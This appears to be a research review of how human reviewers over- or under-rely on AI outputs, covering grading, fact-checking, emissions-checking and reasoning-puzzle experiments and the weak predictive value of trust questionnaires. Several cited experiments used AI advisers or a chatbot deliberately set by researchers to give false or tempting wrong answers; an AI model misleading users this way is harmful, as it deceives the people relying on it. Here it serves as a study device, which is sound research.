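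In those studies, however, people mostly choose between an AI and a person, which reviewers rarely get to do. A reviewer already has the AI's output on the screen, and the alternative to accepting it is to do some work. The AI is also usually an adviser, and people accept AI more readily in that role. Many of the people who want a human recruiter or doctor are imagining themselves as the applicant or patient, with a personal stake in being understood. A recruiter checking an AI's shortlist doesn't have that stake.

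Setting matters too, and 280 of the 287 effects in the analysis by Li and colleagues came from hypothetical scenarios rather than real-world use.

A study's design also limits which errors it can detect. If every output in an experiment is wrong, participants can over-rely but can't under-rely. If an experiment records only whether people favour the AI, it can't show whether they were right to. A recruiter could prefer human judgement and still approve most of a bad AI shortlist, and neither kind of study would show both.

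### Teachers who left harsh AI grades standing

An experiment in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) measured both attitudes and checking in the same 1,339 working teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one piece of student work in their own subject, a list marking each of the answer's five parts as correct or incorrect, and a grade of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong.

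The grade of 5 was harsh for some teachers, whose student had four parts correct and deserved 8, and lenient for the others, whose student had only one part correct and deserved 2. Teachers were also randomly assigned to read that either a colleague or an AI system had given the grade. They then gave their own grade, and the outcome was its distance from the fair one, so a teacher who kept the 5 would be off by three points.

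| Grade shown: 5 out of 10 | Average distance, human label | Average distance, AI label | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh: the work deserved 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Lenient: the work deserved 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When grades were too harsh, the AI label left teachers 0.30 points, or 22%, further from the fair grade after adjusting for their backgrounds. The raw gap was 0.20 points. When grades were too lenient, the label made no significant difference. The interval for lenient grades is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh grades, but in a model that combined both cases, the label's effect did depend on whether the grade was too harsh or too lenient.

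Whether a grade was attributed to an AI or a colleague mattered less than how far teachers ended up from the fair grade under either label. Even when the grade was attributed to a colleague and teachers had a list that gave away the answer, they ended up 1.38 points from the fair grade on harsh errors and 1.93 on lenient ones. Overall, teachers were worse at correcting lenient errors, whichever label the grade carried. Some of this may be ordinary generosity towards students, but a designer who focused only on the "AI" label would miss the larger part of the problem.

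After grading, teachers rated the source of the grade on ability, fairness, intent, responsibility and whether they understood its reasoning. They rated the AI lower than the colleague. In the lenient case, the gap was around two points on an 11-point scale for several of these qualities. Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant; if anything, it went the other way." The experiment supports the first half of that statement better than the second, because it randomly assigned the source labels, not distrust.

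Goulas and colleagues then estimated how much of the label's effect each belief explained. For harsh grades, perceived ability accounted for about 73% of the effect and perceived responsibility for about 47%. These shares overlap because each belief was estimated separately. They conclude that teachers let a strict AI grade stand when they see the system as competent and accountable, perhaps because strictness looks like competence. For lenient grades, low ratings on all five beliefs were associated with more correction.

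The explanation for harsh grades doesn't fit the ability ratings well. It depends on the AI label raising perceived ability, but teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague even in the harsh case, though by a smaller margin. They also rated ability after grading, so they may have matched their ratings to how they had just graded. The difference between harsh and lenient errors is better supported than the explanation for it.

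The effect on harsh grades appeared among teachers under 51 (0.46 points), those with a postgraduate degree (0.44) and those who rated their own technological literacy highly (0.49), and was close to zero among their counterparts. The intervals for some of these groups overlap, so the contrasts are tentative. For review design, the bigger limitation is that each teacher saw only one grade, which was always wrong, so the experiment can't distinguish teachers who recognised a wrong grade from those who would have changed any grade.

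### Fact-checkers who under-used a confident AI

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found the opposite problem in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. They asked 1,501 people online to judge whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true, and showed them an AI's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. The estimates were calibrated, so about 80% of the statements that the AI rated at 80% were true. Participants could search the web, earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and were told after each answer whether the statement was true.

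People were right 73.5% of the time, while copying the AI on every statement would have scored 73.3%. The totals are close because two large differences cancel out. When the AI put the probability at 50%, which favored neither answer, people were right 62% of the time. When it put the probability below 33% or above 69%, people did worse than if they had followed it.

In a second experiment, with new participants, people scored 68.9% without the AI's estimates and 72.3% with them. The highest score, 74.9%, came from letting the AI decide the statements it was confident about and having people judge the rest with its estimates. Hiding the estimates from people barely changed the score (74.7%).

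People could under-use the AI because they think too little of it or because they think too much of themselves. To separate the two, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight people gave to each source. A simple version of the calculation uses log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of "true" divided by the probability of "false":

final log-odds = b × (AI's log-odds) + c × (log-odds from the person's own evidence)

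If the two sources are independent, and true and false statements are equally common, both weights should ideally be 1. The fact-checkers gave the AI a weight of 0.8 and themselves a weight of 1.6. Suppose the AI gives a statement an 80% chance of being true, and the person's own evidence points to 30%. The ideal weights give 63%, so the statement is probably true. The fact-checkers' weights give 44%, so the person overrules the AI.

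In a fuller version of this model, correcting participants' overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, and correcting their neglect of the AI would raise it by 0.1. The model assumes that everyone combines evidence in the same way, but simpler figures also suggest overconfidence: 29% of the statements that participants called definitely false were true.

Professionals may make different mistakes from amateurs. In an earlier study, radiologists gave the AI a weight of 0.26 and themselves 0.87, which suggests that they distrusted the AI but were not very overconfident. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals know their own abilities but discount outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to advice. This is a guess from two studies with different tasks, but it matters to designers because radiologists who distrust the AI need evidence about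 the AI, while overconfident amateurs need evidence about their own mistakes.

The fact-checkers also worked less when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement it was certain was true than on one it rated at 50%. Some of this reduction is sensible, since searching helps less when the answer is nearly settled, but it also sounds like the start of automation bias. The loss in quality was small and confined to statements the AI rated as probably false, where the share that people would have judged correctly on their own evidence fell by 2.7 percentage points. Putting too much weight on what they found, despite having looked less, hurt them more.

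### How one habit produces both errors

The teachers had a list that settled the grade, so they should have given the AI's 5 no weight, and any pull towards it was over-reliance. When the AI was confident, the fact-checkers usually had weaker evidence than it did, so they should have given its estimate a lot of weight, and holding back was under-reliance. Someone who always moves halfway towards advice would make both errors. If their own estimate is 100 and the AI's is 80, they end at 90, which is relying too much if the truth is 100 and too little if it is 80.

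The comparison is imperfect because the teachers saw only a grade, while the fact-checkers saw a probability. The fact-checkers also never received advice from a human, so they might have under-used a person's estimate just as much. Still, the two results suggest that a designer should first work out whether the reviewer or the AI usually has better evidence when they disagree, and then ask what the reviewers are like.

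### How often users question AI in ordinary use

Experiments prompt people to consider whether the AI is right, which they may not do in ordinary use. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied real chatbot conversations from two public collections. They found 368,644 user replies to checkable claims or recommendations from an AI. Users asked for support ("What is your source?") or disputed the answer in 28.7% of these replies, and carried on without doing either in the other 71.3%.

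The 71.3% no doubt includes many answers that were fine, and nobody established which were wrong, so it is not a rate of over-reliance. An AI model sorted the replies. A human reader agreed with about nine in ten of the checks and challenges it identified, but nobody measured how many it missed. Users may also have checked elsewhere. Anthropic's *How people check Claude's work*, a survey of 129 people taking its courses, found that they usually check an answer by comparing it with something outside the conversation.

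The distribution is more useful to a designer than the average. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five such replies, users questioned more than 70% of answers. These sceptical conversations were more common in technical help (14.0%) and information seeking (12.4%) than in writing (5.2%). The topic, the kind of request and how far the conversation had gone were better predictors of whether users would question an answer than its wording was, but none of these predicted it well.

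The answers also gave users little to check. Software flagged 31.9% of them as appealing to research, reports or experts, while 1.33% contained a web address. The software was often wrong, but even after correcting for this, appeals to authority outnumbered web addresses by about 16 to one. A reviewer who sees "according to the official guidance" without the guidance has to find it before checking the claim.

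People may also check AI output less when it looks finished. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) examined 9,830 conversations with its model Claude. When Claude produced something like a document, an app or a piece of code, users gave more detailed instructions but were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context. Anthropic notes that these users may have tested the output outside the chat, and that precise facts may matter less in such tasks. Many AI outputs that reach a formal review are finished documents, so it is worth testing for this pattern by planting errors in them.

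### When the AI is more accurate than the reviewer

Many predictive AI tools now match or outperform people, and this changes what a disagreement means. Suppose an AI is right on 95% of yes-or-no cases, a reviewer working alone is right on 80%, and their mistakes are unrelated. If a is the AI's accuracy and h is the reviewer's, then

chance that the AI is right when they disagree = a(1 − h) ÷ [a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)]

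Here the reviewer and the AI disagree on 23% of cases, and the AI is right in 83% of those. A reviewer who always overrules the AI when they disagree lowers the accuracy of the whole process from 95% to 80%. If both were right 80% of the time, each would be right in half of their disagreements.

The same formula works for a single case if h is the reviewer's real chance of being right about that case. The reviewer should replace the AI's answer only when that chance is higher than the AI's. A reviewer who feels certain may still be less likely to be right than the AI. When the fact-checkers said that a statement was definitely true, they were right about 84% of the time, which would not justify overruling an AI that is right 95% of the time.

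A reviewer needs much less evidence to flag an output for a second look than to replace it. Suppose the reviewer's own evidence alone makes it 70% likely that the output is wrong. Combined with the AI's 95% accuracy record, the chance of an error is about 11%, which is far too low to justify replacing the answer. But if missing an error is ten times as bad as raising a false flag, the reviewer should flag anything with more than a 1-in-11 chance of being wrong, or about 9%. As AI systems improve, reviewers should therefore replace fewer answers on their own authority but still be willing to send doubtful ones for a second look, which requires a form with more options than "accept" and "correct".

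An AI's overall accuracy can mislead reviewers. An AI that is right 95% of the time overall may be right only 60% of the time on handwritten forms, and a reviewer who is right 80% of the time on those forms should usually overrule it when they disagree. Reviewers need the AI's accuracy on each kind of case, or a calibrated estimate of how likely each output is to be correct.

Under-reliance also does more harm when the AI is better. A better AI gives more estimates close to 0% or 100%, the range in which the fact-checkers did worst compared with the AI alone. But its errors also become rarer and so easier to miss. A reviewer of a very accurate system can therefore overrule it too often and still accept most of its mistakes.

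### A guide for the designer

The table lists what tends to push reviewers each way.

| Feature | Pushes towards accepting too much | Pushes towards rejecting too much |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The reviewer could settle the case by looking, but the AI's answer is already there | The AI knows more, but the reviewer has already formed an opinion |
| Task | It seems impersonal, and AI seems better at it than people | It seems personal or moral, or involves private data |
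| Label and role | A highly capable adviser | A system that acts alone or imitates a person |
| Direction of error | The AI is too strict | No clear push, although reviewers may miss many lenient errors from any source |
| Feedback | Reviewers never learn which accepted outputs were wrong | Reviewers see the AI's mistakes but not their own |

The rows on task and on label and role rest on the largest samples, but those studies measured preferences rather than checking. The row on error direction rests on one experiment with one kind of grade. In the feedback row, experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues support the right-hand entry for people choosing a forecaster, while the left-hand entry is a reasonable inference. Feedback does not quickly correct under-use, since the fact-checkers saw the correct answer after every statement and still under-used the AI, though they had only 30 statements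 to learn from. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined a large set of human–AI experiments and found that participants typically took part in a single session, so reviewers with months of practice may behave differently.

The features often conflict. In hiring, the personal nature of the task suggests that recruiters will reject too much of an AI's advice. But the AI's role as an adviser and the near absence of feedback on its wrong rejections suggest the opposite. Recruiters never see wrongly rejected applicants at work, while they meet wrongly recommended ones at interview. They could easily come to distrust the AI's recommendations to interview while rarely questioning its rejections. A pilot for such a review should therefore plant wrong rejections as well as wrong recommendations.

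## Predicting reliance from questionnaires about trust and attitudes to AI

The features of a task suggest how reviewers in general will behave. The quickest way to try to predict how a particular reviewer will behave is a trust questionnaire, which takes a few minutes. If its scores predicted reliance, an employer could identify the people likely to accept too many AI outputs before they reviewed any.

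### What the questionnaires ask

The most cited questionnaire is one that Jian and colleagues published in 2000, according to *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023). It has 12 statements about a particular system, some expressing trust and some distrust. A short form, the S-TIAS, has three. Other questionnaires cover machines in general, or AI's place in society.

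| Questionnaire | Built to measure | Example statement, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Jian scale | Trust in one system | The system is dependable; I am wary of the system |
| S-TIAS | The same, in three items | I can trust the system |
| Propensity-to-trust scales | Readiness to trust machines before using a particular one | I usually trust machines until I have a reason not to |
| Complacency-potential scale | Attitudes to everyday automation that might lead to poor monitoring | Medical scanners give very reliable diagnoses |
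| General attitude scales | Views of AI and its effects | AI has many beneficial uses; AI is dangerous |

The first two make sense only once someone has used the system or at least seen it described. An employer can give the other three to a job applicant.

Researchers often reverse the answers to questionnaire items about distrust and average them with the rest. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), for instance, measures propensity to trust AI with five statements of trust and one reversed statement of distrust. This treats distrust as the opposite of trust, which it may not be. A US Army report, *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors* (Wright, Fiore and colleagues, 2024), treats the two as separate. If they are, someone who thinks a system is very capable but stays wary of it gets the same middling average as someone with no opinion, even though the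 wary person may well be the better reviewer.

Another weakness of items about a system's motives is that people may have no way to know the answer. The Jian scale, for example, includes an item on whether the system is deceptive. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes experiments with AI advisers instructed to make false claims. Even when participants matched their reliance to the quality of the advice, they were unsure whether the false claims were deliberate or honest mistakes.

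Two trust scales may also measure different things. In *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024) used data from earlier experiments to compare the Jian scale with one based on Lee and See's theory, and found that the two did not capture the same construct. A finding about trust from one questionnaire therefore may not hold with another.

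### The average correlation between trust and reliance

The average correlation across people between trust in automation and reliance on it is "quite low", according to *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), which collected experiments that measured both. The experiments measured trust with questionnaires, and measured reliance, which the paper calls "dependence", by how often people used the automation or agreed with it. Many researchers have used reliance as a measure of trust, which assumes that the two rise and fall together.

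The average correlation between trust and dependence is 0.15 in the first chapter of Patton's dissertation, which appears to be an earlier version of the review. Squaring this shows that trust accounts for about 2% of the variation in dependence. If an employer split people into a more trusting half and a less trusting half, about 55% of the more trusting half would also be in the half that relies more on the system, assuming normally distributed scores, compared with 50% by chance.

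The 25 correlations range from −0.23 to 0.71, but the extremes come from samples of only 18 and six people. Several correlations come from the same participants, so they are not independent. One paper gave a figure for a significant correlation but not for a non-significant one, which may raise the average a little. Weighting the listed correlations by sample size gives an average of about 0.17, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the method of averaging.

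Trust may predict how much people check automation better than it predicts whether they accept its output. In studies that tracked eye movements, people who trusted the automation more looked at it less, with an average correlation of −0.31. That average comes from only three correlations, in samples of 35 and six people, so the evidence is weak.

People can also monitor automation less without trusting it more. Patton describes an experiment by Zhang and Yang (2017) in which a heavier workload made people look less at the automated task without changing their trust. In another, by Karpinsky and colleagues (2018), people under a heavier workload looked less and trusted less. A reviewer with too much to do may therefore check an AI's output less even as their trust in it falls.

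Patton and Wickens found that trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence when experimenters made automation more reliable. This is compatible with a low correlation between trust and reliance across people, because a better system can raise both for everyone even if the person who trusts it most is not the one who relies on it most.

### A stronger correlation that needs checking

A much higher figure, 0.425, comes from Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*. They asked 208 people online to judge an AI fact-checker's verdicts on eight claims, half of which the AI got wrong. For each claim, participants could open two evidence documents and then chose to use the AI's verdict or do more research. Participants used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. Afterwards they filled in a trust questionnaire, scored from 10 to 50.

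With 208 people, a correlation of 0.425 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.31 to 0.53, well above Patton's average. In the median-split example, a correlation of that size would raise the 55% to about 64%. The practical difference is modest, because in the paper's regression someone who scored ten points higher on trust used the AI's verdict on less than one extra claim out of eight.

The paper also reports correlations of −0.35, −0.17 and −0.35 within its three groups, which saw different kinds of explanation. These figures and the positive overall correlation cannot both be right. Three negative correlations can combine into a positive one only if the groups differ a lot on average, with the most trusting group also using the AI far more. These groups hardly differed. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a thesis that reprints the study,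 gives their average trust scores as 33.4, 33.9 and 32.0, and they used the AI's verdict on 52%, 58% and 54% of claims.

The most likely explanation is that the paper mislabelled a result. The three within-group figures average −0.29, exactly the correlation the paper reports between trust and how often people used the evidence. If the figures belong to that analysis, the 0.425 still holds. The thesis repeats the same numbers, so until someone corrects or reanalyses them, 0.425 is plausible but unconfirmed.

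Participants with less trust more often said they had based their decision on the evidence, while those with more trust more often used the AI's explanation (a correlation of 0.26). One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". This fits the eye-tracking results and comes from a much larger sample. But none of these correlations separates right verdicts from wrong ones, so they don't show whether the trusting participants accepted more wrong verdicts in particular or more verdicts overall.

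### Sceptics and enthusiasts checking emissions figures

The largest experiment on attitudes does separate the two. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each person saw ten tables, each with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and marked the figure as correct or incorrect. ("Scope" refers to a category of emissions, such as those from purchased electricity.) The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, copying the kinds of mistakes that language models had made on the same task.

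The experiment randomly varied three things. The first three suggestions were either all correct or all incorrect. Some participants had to type the correct value whenever they flagged an error, while others only had to flag it. Half were offered a £0.75 bonus, on top of a £1.95 fee, if they finished in the most accurate 10%. Participants' scores were based on the last seven tables, four with errors and three without.

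A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered six questions about AI and automation. Their attitudes predicted their performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. The half who were more negative about AI missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, but rejected more correct values. The pattern held after adjusting for demographics, time spent and the experimental conditions.

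The bonus had no meaningful effect. It may have been too small or too unlikely to motivate people, or they may already have been doing their best on a task that was partly too hard for them. They caught 82% of errors that looked like typing mistakes but only 31% of those that took an understanding of the accounting rules to spot. On one difficult table where the AI's figure was right, only 21% of people accepted it.

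Whether the first three suggestions were right or wrong also made no difference. In the work of Dietvorst and colleagues, participants did lose confidence in a model after seeing it err, but they saw the correct answers. Participants here did not, so those who failed to notice the early errors had no reason to become more careful. Beck and colleagues suggest two other possible explanations: that people arrived with beliefs too firm for three examples to change, or that they judged each table without regard to the earlier ones.

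The strongest predictor can still be a weak one. In their preprint, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) show the attitude effects in charts but don't give them as numbers. With 1,230 people, a correlation of only about 0.06 would be statistically significant, so the effect may be no larger than Patton's average of 0.15.

### Criterion or sensitivity

The sceptics may have been better at telling right values from wrong ones, or just more willing to flag values as wrong. Four of the seven scored tables contained errors, which favours people who flag a lot. Without checking anything, someone would score 57% by flagging every value and 43% by accepting every value.

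Suppose a sceptic and an enthusiast have the same sensitivity, a d′ of 1, but different criteria: −0.1 for the sceptic and 0.3 for the enthusiast. The standard model gives these results:

| | Sceptic | Enthusiast |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 73% | 58% |
| Correct values rejected | 34% | 21% |
| Accuracy when 4 in 7 values are wrong | 70% | 67% |
| Accuracy when 1 in 10 values is wrong | 66% | 77% |

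These invented reviewers show the same pattern that Beck and colleagues found. The sceptic misses fewer errors, rejects more correct values and is more accurate overall, but is no better at telling errors from correct values. In ordinary work, where errors are rarer, the sceptic would be less accurate, but would still have the better record if missed errors were harmful enough.

Since the real sceptics missed fewer errors but rejected more correct values, at least part of their advantage must come from their criterion, meaning how readily they flagged values. It is harder to tell whether they also had better sensitivity, meaning the ability to tell errors from correct values. The typing requirement offers a rough test. People who had to type a correction flagged fewer values, missed more errors and rejected fewer correct values, much like the enthusiasts. Yet their accuracy was slightly higher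 than that of people who only had to flag (68% against 66%), and the two groups did not differ after adjustment. If flagging readily were enough to raise accuracy on these tables, the typing requirement should have lowered accuracy by discouraging flagging. It didn't, which is some reason to think the sceptics were also better at spotting errors.

The test is rough because having to type a correction may do more than discourage flagging. To supply the right value, people must look for it in the table, and they may find that the AI was right. Calculating d′ and c for each attitude group would give a direct answer, and needs only the group's two error rates. The false-flag rate would still be a weak basis for judging anyone's skill, because it comes from only three correct tables, one of which nearly everyone got wrong.

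### What the survey subset can support

Beck and colleagues surveyed 3,187 people who matched the US adult population on age, sex and ethnicity, then invited all of them to a task that appeared unrelated. 39% completed it. To reach their target, the researchers recruited 1,554 more participants who had not taken the survey. The findings about attitudes therefore come only from the survey respondents who chose to return for the task.

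One strength of the design is that the survey came a week before the task, so doing the task can't have changed the answers. Most participants had done hundreds of other online tasks, so few are likely to have had the survey in mind during this one.

However, neither returning nor being a sceptic was random. People who like AI might return for almost any task, while sceptics might return only if they are unusually conscientious. The returning sceptics would then do better because they are conscientious, but their better performance would be wrongly attributed to their scepticism. Nothing indicates that this happened, but the survey measured nothing that could rule it out. For the same reason, the result gives no reason to think that making reviewers more sceptical would make them more accurate.

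The people who took no survey were about as accurate as the enthusiasts and missed a similar share of errors. This may be because ordinary online workers are fairly keen on AI, or because people who return for a second task are more careful. Either way, the people an employer would normally recruit for such work may resemble the enthusiasts more than the sceptics.

In the older experiment by Singh and colleagues described earlier, by contrast, people who scored high on the complacency-potential scale caught more of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant. Beck's study deserves more weight because its sample is far larger and its task is closer to reviewing AI outputs. But given the conflict, enthusiasm may not lead to missed errors in every kind of review.

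### Why the correlations differ

Timing probably explains part of the gap between 0.15 and 0.425. Warren's participants rated their trust after deciding eight times whether to use the AI. Someone who has just accepted six verdicts out of eight may conclude that they must trust the system. Patton traces this idea to Thomas Sheridan, who suggested in 1989 that people come to trust what they depend on. A correlation that includes this effect overstates how well a questionnaire given beforehand would predict behaviour.

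The wording of the questions also matters. Warren and colleagues used a scale that covers intentions as well as beliefs, and Sun's thesis renames the result "subjective reliance". Predicting people's reliance on a system from whether they say they would rely on it is less informative than predicting it from their general view of AI. Verí (2026) makes a related point in *Beyond AI Literacy*, that the Jian scale and the S-TIAS predict people's intention to rely but don't measure competence.

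Beck's six questions were about AI in general, yet the answers still had some predictive value a week later, so a close match between scale and task can't be the whole explanation. This may be because participants learned little about the AI while using it, so their existing attitudes had more influence on their behaviour. If so, general attitudes should predict behaviour best in a reviewer's first days with a system, and less well once the reviewer has seen many of its errors.

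Noise in the measure of behaviour also lowers correlations. A person's decisions on seven tables are a poor guide to how they usually decide. The standard formula is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the questionnaire × reliability of the behaviour score)

A true correlation of 0.30 would appear as about 0.15 if the questionnaire had a reliability of 0.9 and the behaviour score had a reliability of 0.27, the figure calculated earlier for a test with 20 planted errors. Patton's average may therefore understate how closely trust is related to a reviewer's long-run habits, though even a correlation of 0.30 accounts for only 9% of the variation.

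Finally, reviewers weigh their trust in AI against their confidence in themselves. In Patton's own experiments, people used automation more when their trust in it was high relative to their self-confidence. A questionnaire that asks about both should predict reliance better than one that asks only about trust, and it needs only a few more questions.

### What a score can be used for

Trust scores are more useful for monitoring a system than for assessing a reviewer. Ratings respond to reliability faster than behaviour does, so a fall in a team's average score after a system update may be an early sign that reviewers have noticed a problem, even if they accept as many outputs as before. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, participants who received no feedback failed to match their reliance to the quality of their advisers, but their trust ratings still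 partly reflected that quality.

Asking reviewers a more concrete question, such as how many of the last 50 outputs they think were wrong, may work better still. In one of those experiments, people's estimates of how often human advisers made mistakes matched the advisers' records, while their ratings of the advisers' reliability did not. The finding concerned human advisers, so it needs testing with AI, but the question is easy to ask and an employer can compare the answers with an audit.

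Questionnaire scores also help to explain why a reviewer misses many planted errors. If the reviewer reports high trust, showing them the system's past mistakes is a sensible first step. If the reviewer reports low trust, workload or missing evidence is a likelier cause, and more warnings are unlikely to help.

A survey can show whether a team's members all lean toward or against AI. Beck and colleagues point out that AI researchers tend to view AI favourably, and may therefore miss more errors when they evaluate AI systems. A company whose reviewers all come from the group that built the system has some reason to look for reviewers outside that group.

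The evidence does not justify using a trust score to hire, reject or certify an individual. The correlation is too low, and nobody has shown that the score reflects sensitivity rather than readiness to flag. Applicants can also easily guess which answers the employer wants.

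## Predicting reliance from personality and thinking style

An employer who can't select reviewers by their attitude to AI might look at more general traits. Personality researchers usually score people on the Big Five: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and other negative emotions). Researchers on thinking style often measure need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys thinking hard, for example by asking whether they avoid situations that call for deep thought. Checking an AI's work takes mental effort, but the evidence only partly supports the prediction that people who enjoy such effort will check more and let fewer errors through.

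### Reasoning puzzles with an unreliable chatbot

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with a total of 1,372 people. Participants attempted seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10.

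In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot as often as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time.

People consulted the chatbot on just over half the puzzles. Those who consulted it followed its answer 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong. These rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.6, meaning that they could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, and a criterion (c) of about 1.1, meaning that they rejected an answer only when they were very suspicious of it. They were also more confident than the people working alone (77% against 65%), and those who met more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

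Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny. But the 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were the tempting ones and some people would have given them anyway. People also chose when to consult it, probably more often when they were stuck. Comparing the randomly assigned groups is fairer. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while those with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong.

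### What predicted following wrong answers

After the puzzles, participants filled in questionnaires and took a two-minute test of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. The table gives odds ratios for someone who scored one standard deviation higher on each trait. A ratio above 1 means the behaviour was more likely.

| Trait | Consulting the chatbot | Solving the puzzle when the chatbot was wrong | Following a wrong answer after consulting |
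|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI | 1.64 | 0.36 | 3.47 |
| Fluid intelligence | 0.70 (not significant) | 1.96 | 0.23 |
| Need for cognition | 0.65 | 1.86 | 0.74 (not significant) |

An odds ratio multiplies odds, not probabilities. If someone with average trust follows 79.8% of wrong answers, the odds are about 4 to 1. Multiplying by 3.47 gives odds of nearly 14 to 1, or 93%, for someone one standard deviation more trusting. Dividing by 3.47 gives odds of about 1.1 to 1, or 53%, for someone one standard deviation less trusting. The real gap is probably smaller, because the ratio comes from a model that allows for differences between people and puzzles, and such models tend to produce larger ratios than those calculated from raw percentages.

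A bigger problem is that people filled in the trust questionnaire after the task, as in the experiment by Warren and colleagues, so catching the chatbot's mistakes may have lowered their trust. This matters less for the intelligence test, since a few puzzles are unlikely to change how well someone reasons.

People with a high need for cognition solved more of the puzzles on which the chatbot was wrong, but those who consulted it were not significantly less likely than other users to follow its wrong answers. Consulting the chatbot less can explain only part of their better performance. If they were otherwise like everyone else, consulting it less would have raised their success on these puzzles from 31.5% to about 34%, whereas the odds ratio of 1.86 implies about 46%. The rest of the difference probably came from being better at the puzzles or from a resistance to wrong answers that the experiment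 was too small to detect. The 95% confidence interval for following wrong answers runs from 0.36 to 1.51, so the data are consistent with a large effect in either direction.

Shaw and Nave also measured need for closure, which is how much someone wants a definite answer instead of ambiguity. It did not predict who consulted the chatbot, but among people who did, those who scored higher were more likely to adopt its answers (odds ratio 2.11). The interval for this estimate only just excludes no effect, so the result needs repeating.

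### Time pressure, pay and feedback

The second experiment gave 485 people access to the chatbot, and about half of them had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. Trust again predicted following the chatbot's answers, with an odds ratio of about 2.5, but neither fluid intelligence nor need for cognition did. This analysis combined right and wrong answers, so it may not contradict the first experiment's result on intelligence. Someone who is better at telling right answers from wrong ones follows more of the right ones and fewer of the wrong ones, so the total they follow may not change. These results would fit intelligence affecting sensitivity and trust affecting the criterion.

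Pooling all the experiments gave clearer results for need for cognition. When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 73.2% of the time, rejected its answer and solved the puzzle 19.7% of the time, and rejected its answer but got the puzzle wrong 7.1% of the time. A higher need for cognition roughly halved the odds of following the wrong answer rather than correcting it (odds ratio 0.46). But correcting it requires solving the puzzle, so this comparison can't separate willingness to question the chatbot from skill at puzzles.

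In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned after every puzzle whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for the rest, and also followed more of its right answers (92.2% against 87.6%). Their sensitivity was about 1.2, compared with about 0.3 for the rest. Their odds of rejecting a wrong answer were 4.25 times as high, a larger difference than the first experiment found between people one standard deviation apart in trust. Because the same people received both the money and the feedback, the experiment doesn't show which helped. Beck and colleagues found that a bonus without feedback made no meaningful difference.

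### How stable over-reliance is

Over-reliance may be a lasting habit even if none of these traits predicts reliance well. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) found that it lasted for at least 20 minutes. Their participants chose medicines for imaginary aliens by applying a set of rules to each alien's symptoms. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Over-reliance was the share of second-best and wrong recommendations that a person accepted.

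Swaroop and colleagues ran an experiment with 316 people, some of whom worked without AI. They split those who used the AI into a more reliant half and a less reliant half. The half a person was in during the first ten minutes predicted their half during the next ten. Judging from the test statistics, about 68% stayed in the same half, compared with 50% by chance.

That figure could be too low or too high. People without a timer took about 76 seconds per puzzle, so they saw only about six poor recommendations in the session, which makes scores noisy and hides some of the real stability. The figure could be too high because the way people received the AI's advice also affected how often they accepted it. Among those working against a timer, people who saw the recommendation first accepted 59% of the poor ones, compared with 44% for people who answered before seeing it. Nobody changed groups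 during the session, so some of the stability may come from the procedure instead of the person.

Swaroop and colleagues found that neither the Big Five personality traits nor need for cognition significantly predicted over-reliance. They suggest this may be because their puzzles were enjoyable enough to engage even people who dislike hard thinking, or because they measured each trait with only a few questions. The result doesn't rule out a modest link, but it suggests that a reviewer's early behaviour is a better guide to over-reliance than a short personality questionnaire.

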